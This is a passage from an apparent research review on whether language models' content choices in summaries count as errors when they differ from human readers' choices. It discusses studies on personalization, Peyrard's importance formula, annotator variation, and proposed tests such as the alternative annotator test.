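The combined prompt was difficult because it asked for comprehensive detail and formulas as well as brevity. Models usually followed the other requests. When the prompt asked only for a detailed summary, each of the five models wrote one at least 96% of the time.

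Three older models that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the students' summaries did worse. More than 75% of these models' summaries were over 800 words, although most students wrote between 200 and 800. Luo and colleagues conclude that neither fine-tuning nor prompting captures human writing preferences well.

That conclusion may be right about length, but the experiment provides little evidence about content selection, because most of the preferences concern form. Only the amount of detail affects which facts belong in the summary. GPT-4o's average ROUGE-1 score ranged from 31 to 35 across the five kinds of prompt, but the paper gives no score for a plain request, so we can't tell whether the instructions helped. It also doesn't report a human ceiling, meaning how closely one student's summary matched another's, although the researchers had about 200 summaries of each set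 of notes and could have measured it.

Fine-tuning was also unlikely to capture individual preferences. The training data paired each set of notes with roughly 160 different summaries, and the input didn't identify which student wrote each one. Without that information, a model can't learn that one student wants formulas and another wants an overview.

This design would be a much better test if half of the students summarized the notes for someone revising for an exam and the other half for someone deciding whether to take the course. Researchers would give the model one of these purposes or neither, then compare the content of its summaries with the students' summaries from both groups. If stating the purpose helps, the model's exam summary should match the students' exam summaries better than its other two summaries do.

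### Writing for a particular reader

When Laban and colleagues gave models and people the same question, two models scored slightly higher than people on coverage. This is the best earlier hint that stating the reader's need helps, but the study didn't include a request for a summary without the question, so it can't show how much the question contributed. Merely mentioning a reader isn't enough, since asking about a typical reader made the models' predictions worse in the Glasp studies.

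Much of the recent work on adapting summaries concerns style. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to infer a user's preferences from their edits to a summary. The prompt lists word choice, sentence length, tone and punctuation, but not which facts the user added or removed. The tests in *Information Satisfaction* (2026) go beyond style. In one, a model rewrites a summary for a different audience and may change which information it emphasizes.

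Changing the emphasis could also lead readers to learn different things from the same story. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. One journalist had presented research on music and recovery from surgery through Taylor Swift for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones. The choice of musician doesn't change the findings, but Yu and colleagues warn that versions written by a model could differ in their essential claims or qualifications, though the interviews can't show how often that happens.

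Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, came closest to testing whether a summary meets its reader's needs. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, then read a summary it wrote using those questions. Participants scored higher on comprehension questions after reading the personalized summaries and rated them better.

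The gain may not come from participants stating what they wanted to know. They had discussed the review with the chatbot before reading the personalized summary, and they always read the expert-written summaries first. The researchers found no clear sign of gradual learning, but they couldn't rule out an effect of the order. No participant read a GPT-5.2 summary written without their questions, which would have been the most useful comparison.

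The comprehension test also did not quite measure whether a summary met each person's needs, because medical annotators chose the same questions for everyone who read about a given review. Most of these questions concerned the review's motivation and results. Participants did rate how well each summary focused on what they considered relevant, but this rating was closely related to their other ratings of personalization, so it may partly reflect general satisfaction.

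Chan and colleagues also found that personalization can introduce unsupported statements and reinforce what readers already believe. For example, a swimmer who asks only for reasons to keep Harwick's pool open might get a summary that leaves out the cracks in its tank.

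## When a model and a person disagree, is the model wrong?

A model has probably made an error if its summary leaves out something that nearly all of the intended readers need. If those readers would disagree about what to include, a difference between the model and one of them is little evidence that the model is wrong. We can't tell from a correlation between models' choices and people's which of these cases applies to a particular omission. Four tests would help, but researchers have seldom collected the data that all four require.

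### The case for calling it an error

People ask for summaries to avoid reading the whole source, so readers seem to be the only possible judges of whether a summary contains the right things. A sum, by contrast, has a correct answer even if everyone gets it wrong. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) holds that human judgment defines which answers are correct in many tasks that people now give to language models, because there is nothing else to check the answers against.

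Someone who holds this view can accept that people choose differently. A swimmer summarizing the Harwick item has a good reason to include the distance to the next pool, because they need somewhere to swim. A model has no such need, so if it includes the distance and leaves out the cracks, that choice is good only to the extent that it helps whoever reads the summary. The fact that some people would have made the same choice for themselves doesn't justify it.

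### The case for a legitimate reading

The opposing view starts from the fact that readers need different things. Sparck Jones divided a summary's purpose into the situation in which people will use it, its audience and its use. A summary can replace a source, prompt people to read it, or help them find, preview or remember it. One that replaces the Harwick item should give the council's reasons, while one that only prompts people to read the item could leave them out. A model that isn't told the purpose has to assume one, and a person who assumes a different purpose isn't automatically right. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) noted that purpose still received little attention in summarization research, although Sparck Jones had considered it the most important factor.

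Peyrard made the role of prior knowledge precise. In his formula, a fact's importance is proportional to *d*^α / *k*^β, its weight in the source divided by its weight in what the reader already knows. He derived it from four requirements:

1. If two facts have equal weight in the source, the one the reader knows less well is more important.
2. If the reader knows two facts equally well, the one with more weight in the source is more important.
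3. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of the source and the reader's knowledge add together.
4. The importance of all the facts adds up to 1.

Peyrard proved that only formulas of this form meet all four. Suppose α and β both equal 1, and two people want a summary of the Harwick item. The swimmer knows how far away the next pool is, and the council's treasurer knows about the loss:

| | Weight in the item | Swimmer's knowledge | Importance to swimmer | Treasurer's knowledge | Importance to treasurer |
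|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Cracks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Distance | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

If a summary has room for only two facts, it should give the swimmer the closure and the loss, and the treasurer the closure and the distance. A model that reports the closure and the loss chooses correctly for the swimmer but not for the treasurer, and a model that leaves out the closure is wrong for both.

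This explains how two selections can both be right, but there is little evidence that the formula predicts what particular readers need. Peyrard compared its scores with Pyramid scores, using single words as the units. For ordinary news summaries, Kendall's correlation was 0.294, compared with 0.225 for the best older method. But he assumed that readers knew every word equally well, so prior knowledge made no difference to the ranking. The better test was a set of updates for readers who had already seen ten earlier articles. For these, the formula's correlation was 0.211, barely above the 0.205 for Edmundson's 1969 method.

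The formula can also justify almost any selection. The year 1936 could be the most important fact in the item for a local historian who knows everything about the pool except when it opened. So anyone who defends a model's choice this way should name a reader who might plausibly have asked for the summary.

### When people's differences are errors

People who label training data often disagree too, and researchers usually keep the majority's label and treat the others as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that this discards useful information because several labels can be plausible. She called such differences human label variation, which arises when a text is ambiguous, the labeler is unsure, people have different views, or more than one answer is correct. Errors, by contrast, come from causes such as lapses of attention.

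In one of Plank's examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and gets the answer "I'm just mad at my agent". One careful reader could take that as a yes and another as a no. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" for such cases because it implies that the two readings can't both be right.

Asking people for their reasons can help separate variation from error. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of texts according to whether one entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. They explained each of their 1,933 labels in a sentence. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation was valid, which *EVADE* (2025) describes as checking that it supports the label. An unusual label with a valid explanation can then count as variation.

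The same method could work for summaries. A swimmer might leave out the cracks because they only want to know where else to swim, while another reader might leave them out because they skipped that sentence. The summaries could be identical, but only the swimmer has a good reason to omit the cracks.

When people disagree, genuine variation may be a more common cause than error, at least in some tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets recording which answers they preferred, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

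People can also be inconsistent without making an obvious mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) therefore separates what someone believes the right label is from how reliably they express that belief. This matters for summaries because, in Resnick's 1961 study, people often chose different sentences when they repeated the task. Some of the difference between two people's selections is probably this kind of inconsistency. If so, the range of human choices includes some that people wouldn't defend, and a model can fall within that range by making similar choices.

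### Do models and people struggle with the same texts?

If ambiguous texts cause much of the disagreement between models and people, models should disagree with each other about the same texts that people disagree with each other about. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers labeled 100 texts per study themselves, without discussing them, and gave 13 models the same written instructions. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 2026).

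Nakamura and colleagues then set aside one person at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They divided the studies into the seven where people agreed more and the seven where they agreed less:

| | People agreed more | People agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between each model and people (alpha), except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
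| Models gave the same label as the person set aside, clear texts | 89% | 81% |
| Models gave the same label as the person set aside, ambiguous texts | 66% | 65% |

The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On ambiguous texts, the models disagreed with people much more often, and they also disagreed more often with one another. In the studies with more human agreement, two models picked at random gave different labels about 8% of the time when all three people agreed and roughly a quarter of the time when the people were split.

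The models did better than chance even on ambiguous texts. When the other two people disagreed, the person set aside had to agree with one of them, because there were only two possible labels. The 66% is therefore how often the models sided with the majority, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence over a model's. Their results support this but don't show that both labels are defensible, because a difficult text can have one correct reading that people and models both tend to miss.

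One task provides better evidence of ambiguity. When its instructions were rewritten with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with people, though Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from unclear instructions. A request for a summary may be similarly unclear if it doesn't say who the summary is for.

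These findings apply only partly to summaries, because answering one question about a text is much simpler than choosing ten facts out of a hundred. The three people also had no training in the task. A trained team would probably have agreed more, which could make the models look worse by comparison.

### Four tests

#### Is the choice within the range of human choices?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this question into a statistical test. The test leaves out one person and checks, example by example, whether the model or that person agrees better with everyone else. It repeats this for each person, with a small allowance in the model's favour because people cost more. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples.

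Omar and colleagues developed a version for datasets in which different people labeled different examples. It replaces one human label per example with the model's and checks how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, in 201 combinations. The models passed in 35% of these with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each.

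Passing the test shows that a model reflects people's shared judgments about as well as another person would. But the test can't detect mistakes that the model and people share, and a model that passes may still fail to reflect the views of a smaller group. Passing also means little when people barely agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. The highlighting study by Spala and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.16, would not qualify. Both versions of the test judge a model over many examples, so neither can show that one particular omission is wrong.

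#### Does the choice survive reordering?

An order test can reveal a fault in a model without a human standard for comparison, as long as the order of the text carries no meaning.

A model whose summaries don't depend on the order of the source text could still have poor priorities. For example, it might leave out a drug's dose wherever the dose appears. If order does affect a model's summaries, people may be just as sensitive to it.

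#### Does the choice fit the model's stated priorities and the purpose?

Trienes and colleagues found that models often rate a fact as essential and then leave it out of their summaries. This mismatch is evidence of a problem only if the rating and the summary are meant for the same reader, and it doesn't show which of the two is right.

A purpose stated in the prompt is a much firmer standard. If someone asks for a summary to help swimmers find another pool, leaving out the 14 miles is an error even if most people would leave it out of an ordinary summary.

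#### Would the omission change what a reader concludes or does?

Sparck Jones described how to test whether summaries serve their purpose, with librarians who use summaries of book reviews to decide which books to buy. Some librarians would decide after reading only the summaries and others after reading the full reviews. If both groups made the same decisions, the summaries would have served their purpose, whatever they left out.

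Testing a summary by the decisions people make with it comes closest to measuring importance directly. But Sparck Jones warned that this could require a large study with careful sampling, because other things, such as the price of the book, also affect decisions. A disagreement might also come from a poor review rather than a poor summary. And the result would apply only to that decision, so a summary that helps someone decide whether to buy a book might not help someone who wants to know how it ends.

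### Two cases from the expert study

Trienes and colleagues published the experts' reasons for some of their ratings, so we can apply the tests to particular disagreements. They also converted what the model kept into ratings on the experts' scale of 1 to 5. They don't name the model in these examples, but the scores for clinical trials are consistent with GPT-4o's.

| What the question asks about | Kept in summaries | Model's own rating | Experts' average rating |
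|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Astrophysics: broader context | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Astrophysics: relation to existing models or theories | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

#### Statistical results in clinical trials

All three physicians gave statistical results a 5, so the model's low score is outside the human range. They wrote that physicians look for these results, that the results measure a treatment's success, and that reporting is lacking without them. The physicians didn't rate everything highly, and gave 2, 1 and 4 to how a trial selected and divided its participants. The comparison is only informal, because three people rating 21 questions are too few for the test by Calderon and colleagues, and the physicians never wrote summaries of their own.

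The model's behaviour also conflicts with its own rating. A 4 on this scale means "definitely include", and the stated reason for the rating was that readers need statistical results to judge whether the findings are valid and reliable. Only the rating prompt described a reader, which may explain some of the conflict and means we can't say that the summaries failed to meet a stated purpose.

The score of 2.5 may also exaggerate the omission, because a full answer about statistical results can contain many figures. The model kept most of the detail about the main outcome, so a typical summary may have said that a treatment worked but left out some of the numbers. That could still mislead a physician, since "reduced pain" could describe a large improvement or one that patients would hardly notice.

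There are no data for the other two tests. Researchers could run an order test by moving the results in abstracts with labeled sections. To test the effect on decisions, they could ask physicians whether a trial would change how they treat patients, after reading either the full abstract, the model's summary, or the same summary with the missing figures restored. Until someone runs these tests, the physicians' unanimous ratings and the model's own rating make this a probable error in a summary for physicians, but they are weaker evidence of an error in a summary for patients.

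#### The broader context of astrophysics papers

The five astrophysicists rated the broader context 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. The two who gave it a 1 considered it irrelevant because experts would already know it. The one who gave it a 4 called context important, though papers don't always discuss it. One who gave it a 3 thought readers could infer it from the answer to another question.

The model's score of 4.6 is higher than any of the astrophysicists' ratings, but one astrophysicist would definitely have included the context, as the model did, and two others probably would have. This is weak support for the model, because the astrophysicists agreed so little that many different choices would have matched at least one of them.

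The instructions may have contributed to this split. The experts had to imagine a typical reader in their field, but also a summary with enough context to stand alone. An expert who focused on what the reader knows could reasonably give context a 1, while one who focused on making the summary stand alone could give it a 4. In Peyrard's terms, an astrophysicist's prior knowledge makes the context much less important than it would be to a student or a journalist.

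The model rated the context 3.4, so it gave context more space than that rating suggests. Again, the summarization prompt stated no purpose that could settle whether this was a mistake, and there are no data on reordering or readers' decisions. A test of those decisions would have to examine what the context displaced, because including it harms readers only if they lose something more useful.

Including the context is defensible on the available evidence. The same summaries' limited coverage of how the findings relate to existing models or theories is more likely to be an error. The experts rated this information 3.8 on average and the model itself rated it 4.0, but it scored only 1.6 based on what the summaries kept.

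### Can the majority be wrong?

One objection to relying on human judgment is that most people may choose badly. Sparck Jones pointed out that a human summary isn't necessarily the best standard. In studies of document indexing, automatic descriptions that looked quite different from human ones could help people find documents just as well.

A majority can also reflect only one group's needs. The physicians rated a trial's implications and recommendations 1, 3 and 2, mostly because they thought readers should draw their own conclusions, which physicians can do but many patients can't. If seven out of ten people who want a summary of the Harwick item are council staff and three are swimmers, a majority vote on each fact could leave out everything only the swimmers need.

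These are good reasons to ask whose judgment a study has measured. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately for each group the model should serve. The majority may be wrong, but that possibility doesn't show that a model's choices are better. Showing that would take other evidence, such as better decisions by people who read the model's summary. Without such evidence, strong agreement among the intended readers is the best standard available.

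### What if every model makes the same choice?

Another objection is that a choice can be reasonable in one summary but harmful when it appears in all of them. In the earlier example, only one of the four human summaries of the Harwick item mentioned the protest. If those writers were typical, about 25 of 100 human summaries would mention it. If 100 people instead used a model that always reported only the closure, the loss and the cracks, each summary would get a perfect Pyramid score, but nobody who relied on them would learn that 300 people had protested.

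There is some reason to worry about this, since both Trienes and colleagues and the Glasp studies found that different models make similar choices.

This doesn't make any one of the 100 summaries wrong, since a reader with room for three facts may be well served by those three. The harm comes from the lack of variety, which people can cause too, as when many newspapers print the same agency report. The evidence concerns what models select, not what readers end up knowing, since many people still read the source or hear about it from someone else.

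Researchers could measure the loss of variety by counting how many different facts appear in 100 human summaries of a document and in 100 summaries by several models, all with the same word limit. They could then repeat the test with prompts that name different readers. If the models' summaries became as varied as people's, the loss would come largely from how people ask for summaries.
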